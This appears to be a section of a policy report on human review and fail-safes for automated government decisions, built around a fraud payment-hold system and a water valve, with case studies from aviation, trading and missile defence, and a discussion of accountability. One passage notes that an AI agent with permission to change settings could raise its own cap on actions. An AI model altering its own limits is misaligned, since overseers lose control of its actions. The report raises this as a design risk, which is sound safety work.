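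People with the authority to override an AI also need to know which goals justify doing so. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to reject the AI's advice. If an agency judges officials by how much fraud they stop, they will probably hesitate to release a doubtful payment.

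### Approving an AI agent's requests

Some AI agents ask for permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Users who approve almost every request may not be reading them, but a high approval rate alone does not prove this.

Example

An official's approval rate does not show their catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests they refuse. For example, an agent might make 1,000 requests, of which 10 would do harm. One official reads them all and refuses those 10. Another clicks without reading and happens to refuse 10 harmless ones. Both have approved 99% of the requests, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second zero.

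A well-designed agent should seldom ask to do something harmful, so a careful user will approve nearly everything. The same is true of the payment hold. If 90% of flags are right, an official who approves 90% of them may have made no mistakes, or she may have released a tenth of the files at random, which would leave about 1,080 of the 1,200 honest claimants without their money.

A very high approval rate is a reason to check how carefully people review requests. The agency could measure how long reviewers spend on each request and whether they open the relevant file. It could separate trivial requests from dangerous ones, since 500 approvals to read a document are little evidence of how someone would treat a request to delete a database. It could also plant harmful requests in a test environment and count the refusals.

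Research so far offers limited help in judging whether human approval catches the AI's errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between the research and what people do at work.

### From the laboratory to the agency

An agency should not assume that its reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in any of these studies. In many experiments nobody loses money or liberty, so participants have little reason to check carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly.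 Where studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker.

This suggests that laboratory results may be too pessimistic about professionals. A trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, supports this. Researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors had apparently not just adopted its assessments. But similar notes do not show whether any doctor caught an error.

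Field studies are more realistic, but each describes one place and one tool. Allegheny's staff could hear the caller, and Dane County's judge used a simple score in a courtroom. An agency with different files, staff and deadlines needs to measure how well its own reviewers catch the AI's errors.

### Seeded test cases

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) suggests studies in which staff oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. An agency can build a version of this into ordinary work by planting test cases among the real ones. For the payment hold, it could:

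1. Collect closed claims that investigators have examined in full, so that the right answer is known. Some should be honest claims that the system wrongly flagged, and others should be real fraud.
2. Change the names and dates so that the files look current, and make sure that no decision on them can affect a real payment.
3. Mix them into each official's normal queue, at different hours and on busy days as well as quiet ones.
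4. Keep wrong flags about as rare among the test files as they are in real work, or the officials may become unusually alert.
5. Count how many wrong flags officials correct and how many right ones they overturn.

The agency should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not which files are tests. It also has to decide what happens when an official working on a test file wants to call the claimant. A colleague could play the claimant, using the record of the original investigation, because a test without such calls would measure only how well officials read files.

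A small test gives only a very rough estimate of the share of errors officials catch. If they catch 10 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. An agency with ten officials would need far more planted errors to compare individual officials than to judge the whole team.

### Blind second review

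Planted cases can contain only the kinds of error that the agency already knows about. To find other kinds, the agency can give a random sample of real cases to a second official who sees neither the fraud score nor the first official's decision. Colorado's quality reviewers similarly compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

The sample must include cases in which the first official agreed with the system. If an agency checks only overrides, as the workshop participant feared in the case of Avola, it will find officials who were too lenient but miss those who approved a wrongful hold.

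Example

The agency draws 1,000 flagged files at random. A second official spends 30 minutes on each, including a call to the claimant, for a total of 500 hours. Each official has about 130 hours a month for files, so the review takes nearly four officials a month. If 10% of flags are wrong, the sample contains about 100 honest claimants. The first officials released 40 of them, so they caught about 40% of the errors.

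Second reviewers make mistakes too. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect, so the second official's decision is not necessarily right. When the two officials disagree, the agency could ask a third to investigate the case fully. It should also investigate some of the cases where they agree.

The agency can also measure how strongly the score affects decisions by hiding it from the first official in a random tenth of cases, much as Dane County did with its judge. Suppose officials suspend 90% of flagged claims when they see the score and 65% when they do not. The difference does not show which decisions were right, but it would make it hard for the agency to deny that the score was a principal basis for its decisions.

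*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, an official who learns that she releases most honest claimants in the morning but few after four o'clock can change how she works, and her manager can change her caseload.

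The agency should also record when each correction took effect. If a claimant's rent is due on Wednesday and an official releases the payment on Friday, the error will count as caught in the test even though the claimant missed the rent.

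## Whether fail-safes prevent serious harm when nobody approves

Until a person steps in, only a fail-safe can limit the harm from a wrong action. A payment released on Friday comes too late for a claimant whose rent was due on Wednesday, and no reviewer can approve the valve's closure within 8 seconds. Cars, aircraft, weapons and stock markets have had automatic protections for years. The record of those protections includes thousands of prevented crashes and the loss of two airliners with everyone on board.

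### How to design one

An engineer could design a fail-safe in eight steps. In the valve example, the AI can fail by closing the valve unnecessarily or by leaving it open when the water is contaminated. The steps below deal with the first failure.

1. Name the hazard. A mistaken closure cuts off water to a hospital or a fire crew.
2. Choose the safe state. The valve stays closed, but a reserve tank supplies the district.
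3. Set the trigger. The tank opens when pressure in the district's pipes falls below a fixed level.
4. Make the trigger independent of the AI. A mechanical pressure valve needs no software and no data from the AI's sensors, so a fault in either cannot disable it.
5. Limit the effect. After one closure, the AI cannot operate the valve again until an operator resets it.
6. Alert a person. An alarm shows the operator which valve closed, what the sensors read and how long the tank will last.
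7. Allow reversal. The operator can reopen the valve by hand, even if the software has crashed.
8. Test it in operation. Staff close the valve on a quiet night several times a year and check that the pressure holds. They also record every real mistake.

Contamination that the AI misses needs a separate fail-safe, such as a switch that closes the valve whenever a chemical probe's reading passes a fixed limit.

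### Why "off" may be unsafe

If the AI crashes or an operator switches it off, the valve stays where it was. Engineers can instead fit a spring that moves the valve when the power fails, but they have to choose whether it opens or closes, and the better choice depends on what else is happening.

| Situation when the sensors fail | Valve open | Valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| The tank is full | Contaminated water may reach homes | The tank supplies the district for two hours |
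| The tank is empty and there is no fire | Contaminated water may reach homes | Homes and the hospital have no water |
| The tank is empty and a building is burning | Contaminated water may reach homes, but the fire crew has water | The fire crew has no water |

When the tank is empty and a building is burning, it may be better to leave the valve open and warn people not to drink the water. But that would be a mistake if the contaminant were fuel, because spraying it would feed the fire.

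The fail-safe could check the tank level before choosing a position. That would make it safer in some situations, but it would also add a gauge that can break.

### Missed and false activations

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer real dangers but acts more often when it isn't needed. To choose a setting, the agency has to estimate how often each kind of error will happen and how much harm each will do.

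Example

The plant is expected to have 20 contaminations in ten years. Each missed contamination seriously harms 50 people. False closures of the valve seriously harm one person per ten closures if the tank is full, and one person per closure if it is empty. Engineers can close the valve when either of two sensors shows contamination, or only when both do.

| Trigger | Contaminations missed | False closures | People harmed if the tank is always full | People harmed if it is always empty |
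|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | 1 | 400 | 50 + 40 = 90 | 50 + 400 = 450 |
| Both sensors | 4 | 20 | 200 + 2 = 202 | 200 + 20 = 220 |

The operating limits suggested earlier required both sensors to agree. With these figures, that setting is right when the tank is empty but wrong when it is full. A reliable reserve makes false closures less harmful, so the plant can use a more sensitive trigger.

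The calculation also assumes that someone can compare an illness with a house that burns down. Officials should make that comparison openly when they approve the limits, because otherwise the engineers who set the trigger will make it for them.

### Automatic action that corrects a person

The best records belong to systems that step in when a human driver or pilot fails to act.

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. The non-profit organisation MITRE runs a partnership in which carmakers and the US road safety regulator share data. In its latest study, MITRE (2025) linked vehicle records to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models.

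MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that systems meant to detect pedestrians were much less effective, reducing frontal crashes with people outside a vehicle, including cyclists and wheelchair users, by 9%. An agency therefore cannot assume that a fail-safe effective against one hazard will work nearly as well against another.

The carmakers that supplied the vehicle data have an interest in good results, but the crash reports came from the police. The percentages do not show how often cars braked for no reason. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, considered that error in its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which has separate sections on false activation, on when a failure is permissible and on switching the system off.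 Carmakers were to comply by September 2029. But in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) reported in April that, after litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration, carmakers do not know when the rule will take effect or in what form.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls a fighter jet up when it is about to hit the ground. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). An alarm would not be enough, because sharp turns can make a pilot lose consciousness.

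The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions, but this is a developer's estimate and is harder to verify than the rescues. The rescue counts leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and pull-ups that weren't needed.

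For automatic braking, the trigger and the limit on the effect both worked. The car can detect an obstacle without the driver's attention, and it can only brake. Auto GCAS has a deliberately narrow trigger, since the Air Force's Air Combat Command requires it to act only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. According to Defence Blog, pilots can also override the system, so its action can be reversed.

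Both systems deal with a physical hazard that sensors can measure, and the right response is nearly always the same. The valve shares these advantages, but the payment hold does not.

### MCAS and the single sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic function, MCAS, that adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB, the Australian accident investigator. A similar malfunction on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 killed 157 more, as reported in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

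The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, reviewed the design before letting the aircraft fly again. The faults that FAA (2020) listed correspond to five of the design steps:

- Independent trigger: one faulty sensor could activate MCAS, although the aircraft had two.
- Limited effect: after a pilot corrected the tail and released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the tail by a fixed amount whatever its position, so the pushes added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.
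- Alert: the message that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.
- Reversal: the pilots had to diagnose the problem and respond quickly while the sensor failure was causing several other effects in the cockpit.
- Testing: a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody detected it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots about MCAS or how to override it. The FAA had certified the original design, so it had an interest in presenting the new one as sound. But its account of the faults agrees with that of the Indonesian investigators. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that they also criticised the reliance on one sensor.

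The FAA first ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure, nine days after the Lion Air crash. That left the pilots as the fail-safe, and the second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA then required a design in which safe flight does not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

Boeing's new MCAS software for the 737 MAX compares the readings of both sensors, activates only once for each dangerous angle, and stops moving the tail before the pilots lose too much control. If the sensors disagree, MCAS switches itself off, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. Switching it off is safe here because the aircraft can fly without it.

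### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of automatic trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, explains how it happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

A technician had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When 212 customer orders arrived, the server kept sending buy and sell orders to the market even after the customer orders had been filled. It made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

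The account where Knight's unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit that could have reduced the damage, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit.

The alerts failed as well. Before trading opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alarms and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy.

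Human intervention then made the loss worse. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The SEC already required a fail-safe against such errors. Its Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to:

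- block orders that would exceed credit or capital limits set beforehand;
- block orders that appear wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others;
- review these controls at least once a year; and
- have the chief executive certify each year that they comply.

Knight's staff had reviewed its controls mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that it did not certify the controls themselves. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

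An agency could make the same mistake in an impact assessment. It could truthfully record that the payment-hold system has a daily limit, even if the limit appears only on a manager's screen and the software can exceed it.

### Patriot missiles in a crowded sky

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile-defense batteries fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The batteries also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three crew members, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense.

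Two of the 11 targets were friendly, which matches the 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, though 11 targets are too few for a precise error rate. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, so Patriot shot down about one flight in 20,000. Because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare misidentifications could account for a large share of the shots.

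The same arithmetic applies to fraud detection. If a benefits agency pays a million honest claims a month and its system wrongly flags one in 500, that is 2,000 honest claims flagged every month. An agency that looks only at the error rate per claim could miss how many of its suspensions are wrong.

Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which waiting could be fatal. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) roughly estimated that a missed missile could kill thousands of people and shooting down a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. These figures justify firing readily when missiles are common, but much less so when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

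The trigger failed because its settings did not fit this war. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado, which the software classified as a missile that homes in on radar. Energy Daily reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed generic classification criteria, among other causes.

The independent check, a coded signal that military aircraft transmit to identify themselves as friendly, also failed. The Defense Science Board found that the main identification system performed very poorly. It had done so in many training exercises, but nobody had fixed it. A simpler backup code might have saved the Tornado, but the battery did not have the codes loaded.

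The board recommended giving operators more control over the battery's major actions. This would help only if operators had better information, because a Patriot crew could be almost cut off from other units and had learned to trust the software. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system, described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

### The Überlingen collision

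On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo jet and a Tupolev airliner collided over the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who needed to overcome an automatic system, one of the crews should have obeyed the one on its aircraft.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend, coordinated so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. The warnings were automatic, but the pilots had to carry out the instructions themselves. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigator BFU, gives the times.

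| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both crews descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

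The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

The controller did not know which TCAS instructions either crew had received, because TCAS had no automatic link to his screen. The Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were descending, but he did not notice the message. He was handling two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his telephone lines and the visual collision alert. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to the right, when it was on their left.

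TCAS triggered and worked independently of ground equipment, but the rules failed to settle whether it or air traffic control took priority. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. International rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic body Eurocontrol allowed exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

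The machine should not always have priority. In those last seconds, TCAS had coordinated both aircraft while the controller could see only part of the situation, but on the 737 MAX, MCAS was acting on a false reading and the pilots needed to counter it. An agency has to decide beforehand whether the person or the system prevails in each situation, and must show the person who intervenes what the system has already done. For example, an operator about to reopen the valve after a "false alarm" should be able to see that a second sensor has just confirmed the contamination.

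### What carries over to AI that learns

MCAS and Knight's software followed rules that people had written. Automatic braking is closer to modern AI, because many cars use trained software to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images.

Public operating records for AI that acts alone in water supply, power or cyber defence are hard to find. Most of the recent evidence comes from transport. AvioRadar's *Garmin Autoland saves an aircraft for the first time* describes an automatic landing system's first use in a real emergency, over Colorado. It relays an ABC News report that the pilot had become incapacitated. One landing shows that the system can work, but not how often it would fail.

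Some protections work however the AI reaches its output, such as a tank that opens when pressure falls, a cap on the number of suspensions, or a valve that an operator can turn by hand. But the AI must not be able to interfere with them. An AI agent with permission to change settings could raise its own cap, even without intending to evade it.

Engineers can anticipate a broken sensor, but the ways a learned system can fail are much harder to list. A model can give a wrong answer on an unfamiliar case while every sensor and server is working normally.

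Example

A flood forces thousands of families to move, and many change their bank accounts in the same week. The payment-hold system was trained on data in which sudden account changes often meant fraud, so it gives these families very high fraud scores. No fault alarm sounds, because no equipment has failed.

A fail-safe that reviews only the cases in which the AI is unsure would miss these families, because it relies on the AI to recognise its own errors.

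A second copy of the model would repeat the mistake. A different model trained on the same records probably would too, so an agency that uses two models may in effect have only one. The water plant can use a chemical probe as an independent check, but fraud can't be measured with an instrument.

The payment-hold agency can still limit the number of suspensions without knowing which flags are wrong. Suppose the system flags 1,900 claims on the Monday after the flood, instead of the usual 600. If the payment software stops all new suspensions once the daily total reaches 900, most of the families keep their money while a manager finds out what has changed. But an error that flags 30 more honest people a day would not trigger the limit, and only a regular check of sampled cases would reveal it.

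Past performance is also a weaker guide for a learned system. The braking study needed data from millions of crashes to measure the effect of systems already on the road. An agency that retrains its model every three months changes the system before it can collect a comparable record. After each update, the agency can rerun a fixed set of known cases and keep the cap low until the new version has its own record.

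### What a fail-safe can mean for rights

The payment-hold agency must decide what happens to a claimant when the AI is wrong and no official has noticed. It can keep paying, let suspensions expire, or cap the number of suspensions. These protections differ most when the AI makes many mistakes at once.

Example

Suppose a data fault makes the system flag 3,000 honest claimants in one morning. Ten officials can read about 600 files a day, and the system already flags 600 on a usual day, so they cannot clear the extra files without overtime or more staff.

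| Fail-safe | Honest claimants suspended on Monday because of the fault | Longest wait for the money | What it costs the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | Until an official reaches the file | Nothing extra |
| The payment continues until an official confirms fraud | None | No wait | It pays fraudulent claims until someone reads the file |
| The suspension lapses after five working days | 3,000 | Five working days | It pays fraudulent claims that no official confirms in time |
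| A cap of 100 suspensions a day | At most 100 | Until an official reaches the file | It pays flagged claims above the cap |
| The cap and the lapse together | At most 100 | Five working days | It pays both groups |

Continuing the payment protects honest claimants best, but it does not suit payments the agency could never recover, such as the $50,000 emergency loan.

The cap and the lapse work well together because they limit how many people a fault can affect at once. With at most 100 suspensions a day, each lasting no more than five working days, no more than 500 people can be suspended at any time, whatever goes wrong with the AI. The agency would still have to find the fault, because if it continued for months, new people would be suspended as earlier suspensions lapsed.

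The operating cases suggest how to keep such limits from failing:

- The AI must not suspend the same person again on the same evidence after a suspension lapses. Otherwise it would repeat its mistake as MCAS did.
- The payment software has to enforce the cap and count the days. A limit that only a manager can see would not have stopped Knight.
- When an official releases a payment, the release must override the AI until another official decides otherwise.
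- The agency should tell the claimant on the first day and provide a number to call.

Officials can still stop suspensions from lapsing by confirming hundreds of them at once on the fourth day. The software could require a separate written reason for each, but a hurried official may paste the same sentence into every file.

A safe state is harder to find when a person applies for a benefit for the first time, because there is no payment to continue. If the AI fails to process the claim, the applicant gets nothing. The closest equivalent would be a provisional payment after a fixed number of days, at the risk of paying people who turn out not to qualify.

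Sometimes the safe state for one person endangers another. If an AI flags a childminder as a possible danger to children, letting her licence continue protects her livelihood but may put the children at risk. A short automatic suspension could be justified if an official examines the case within a day or two and she keeps some income in the meantime.

Caps and lapses limit harm that grows with the number of people affected or the number of days. They do little for a person who suffers the full harm at once. An agency can end a wrongful arrest after an hour, but it cannot undo the arrest or an injury that happened during it. For such actions, waiting is the safe state, so the AI should not act until a person has decided.

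## Who answers for an automatic decision, and how it is put right

Software will sometimes act before any person has made a decision, and some of those actions will be wrong. When software suspends an honest claimant's payment, at least four parties were involved: the designers who trained the model, the vendor that sold it, the staff who run it and the official who authorised its use. None of them decided to stop this claimant's payment, but she still needs to know who must answer her and who will pay her what she is owed.

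### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that it is sometimes unjust to blame anyone for what a learning machine does. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose what to do.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides control. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator answers for the results. If it does not, the manufacturer does.
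3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. In those cases nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the system had adjusted itself to the building.

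Matthias also explained why a human check would not close the gap, using another example, software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the software, and the same is true of the valve.

Step 3 is weaker for a model that changes only when the agency retrains it, because someone decides when to retrain it and can test the new version before it is used.

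*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, disputes step 1 using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she knew the risk when she chose to drive. The same reasoning applies to an official who authorises automatic payment holds knowing that some will be wrong.

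According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility may still remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. This exception is narrow, because people in certain roles have a duty to find out what harm could occur. An agency whose own trial showed that a third of suspensions were wrong could not claim that wrongful suspensions were unforeseeable. The officials in the flood example might have an excuse for mistaken flags on the first day, but they would have none if the mistakes continued into the third week.

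An apparent gap in responsibility may also be what philosophers call the problem of "many hands", in which several people are responsible and it is hard to work out each one's share. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, nearly 200 people died. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Most failures of government software are probably of this kind, and good records help more with them than a theory of blame.

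An agency can put a wrong decision right without first deciding who is to blame. The chapter points out that a programmer can often prevent a repeat of the error without anyone being punished, but correcting the model does not give a claimant the money she needs for rent. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. An agency can likewise accept a duty to pay before it knows who made the mistake.

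### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite failure, in which blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. Managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that set off the accident, but kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

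In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the driver as a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails.

Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" can excuse people who share responsibility for a failure. US crash investigators found that the safety driver in the Uber crash had been looking at her phone, though they also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Elish herself accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. An official who has time to read the files but confirms 300 payment holds without opening one deserves some of the blame for any that are wrong.

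In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss consider oversight meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. Before disciplining an official, an agency could ask whether she had all three. If she had seven minutes per file and no access to the bank records, the investigation should move on to whoever set those conditions.

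Experiments suggest that people sometimes blame the human more when an AI is involved, but not always. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an earlier driving experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both had made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

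### Dividing the duties by control

An agency can reduce both problems by deciding before the system starts who controls what, and making each person answer for that part.

| Control | Who usually has it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the risk | A senior official | Whether the known error rate justifies using the system |
| Setting the limits | The official who authorises automatic action | Limits that are too wide, or that the software can exceed |
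| Building and supplying | Designers and vendor | Defects, and weaknesses they knew about and did not disclose |
| Monitoring | The system's manager | Noticing that errors are rising, and reporting it |
| Stopping | The person on duty | Using that power promptly |
| Investigating | Someone outside the programme | Finding causes at every level, including senior decisions |
| Paying and correcting | The agency | Money, records and other people with the same problem |

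One person may have several of these duties, but the official who accepted the risk should not also investigate, because the findings may concern their own decision.

The claimant should be able to deal only with the agency, even if the vendor caused the fault. Otherwise, she would have to work out which of several organisations made the mistake without being able to see the records. The agency can recover its costs from the vendor under their contract.

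A long list of duties could also recreate the problem of many hands, with seven people each blaming another. The official who accepts the risk should therefore answer for anything the list leaves out.

### The signature on the impact assessment

M-25-21 requires someone to sign for the remaining risk after receiving the independent reviewer's comments. Because of that signature, the agency cannot claim that nobody chose to use the system. If the reviewer did the job properly, there is also a record of what the signatory knew.

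But Vought did not specify how senior the signatory must be. He told agencies to let their heads delegate risk acceptance to "appropriate officials" so that they can act quickly. Delegation makes sense for a low-cost tool, but a junior manager who signs for the payment hold and cannot refuse the system or pay for more reviewers would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. The signatory should at least have the power to reject the system and the budget to correct its errors.

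Vought requires the independent reviewer to identify "potential concerns or gaps". Young's 2024 requirement was more specific. Reviewers had to check that the AI worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks, and agencies had to include this check in their process for releasing or overseeing the system.

Neither memorandum requires agencies to publish the name of the person who answers for a system. Some commenters on the 2024 draft had asked for something similar. They wanted each agency's compliance plan, which explains how it will follow the memorandum, to name the officer responsible for each element. They also wanted agencies to disclose who was responsible for each significant decision, action or omission in carrying out the plan.

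OMB declined because Chief AI Officers were already responsible for the plans, and because a fixed public list would cause confusion as staff and duties changed, without adding much accountability. It encouraged agencies to keep such information internally.

The request concerned compliance plans, so OMB did not rule on naming someone for each automatic decision. Its point about outdated lists is fair, but an agency can publish the office that holds each duty and a working contact address, and keep the holder's name in its own records with the dates. That is enough for a claimant, who needs an office that must reply rather than the name of the official who signed two years ago.

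### What a review after the event needs

#### Logs

An investigator must be able to reconstruct what the system did and why. For a payment hold, the log should contain:

- the data the system used, as it stood at that moment;
- the version of the model, the score and the cutoff;
- the operating limits in force;
- the order the system sent and what the payment software did with it; and
- every later step by a person, with the time.

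The fourth item is easy to miss. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI agent diagnoses a patient, another prescribes, a third dispenses and a drone delivers the wrong medicine. Each system may have its own log, but none covers what passed between them. In a benefits office, the fraud model might send a "review" flag that the payment software treats as an order to suspend payments.

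Vought asks agencies to develop ways of tracing what happened as part of their monitoring, but only "where possible". Detailed logs contain private information, so an agency should restrict access to them and eventually delete them, but only after the time for appeals and audits has run out.

#### Notice

Young required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits or a finding that a transaction was fraudulent. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and any right to appeal. Agencies could delay the notice in some cases, such as during an active criminal investigation.

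Notice to individuals is not among Vought's seven minimum practices.

| | Young, M-24-10 | Vought, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required, where consistent with other law and guidance | No minimum practice |
| Human review | "Timely human consideration" and a possible remedy, where practicable | "Timely human review" and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Where an appeal is impossible | The agency must create other human oversight | No such duty |
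| Burden on the person | No unnecessary burden | The same |

Other law fills part of the gap. OMB explained in 2024 that its practices supplement the notice that the Constitution and statutes already require. A benefits agency may still have to send a letter, but M-25-21 does not require the letter to mention AI. A claimant who doesn't know that software flagged her won't think to ask what data it used.

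The third row matters most for the valve. Nobody can usefully appeal a closure that lasted 20 minutes, so Young's rule would have required the plant to provide a substitute for appeal. One substitute, which the plant should adopt even without the rule, is a monthly review in which an engineer from another plant examines every closure and asks the hospital what happened there.

#### A deadline and a reviewer with power

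Both memoranda call for "timely" review, but neither specifies a deadline. The agency should base the deadline on the harm a delay would cause, setting two days, for example, for a claimant who needs the money for food. If the agency misses its deadline, the payment should resume until someone decides the case.

The reviewer must be able to release the money the same day, correct the record and cancel any penalty. A reviewer who can only send a recommendation back to the fraud team cannot put anything right. The reviewer should also be someone other than the official who confirmed the hold.

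#### Similar cases

Software repeats its mistakes, so one successful appeal may reveal many more errors.

Example

An official learns that the woman who receives her sister's benefit is innocent, and releases the payment. The log shows that the system suspended it based on the account holder's name. The agency searches for other suspensions with the same cause and finds 140. Some will involve fraud, so it cannot release all the payments without checking. It moves these cases to the front of the queue and starts with people who share an address or surname with the account holder.

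Without the search, 140 people would each have to discover the fault and appeal.

#### Suspension triggers

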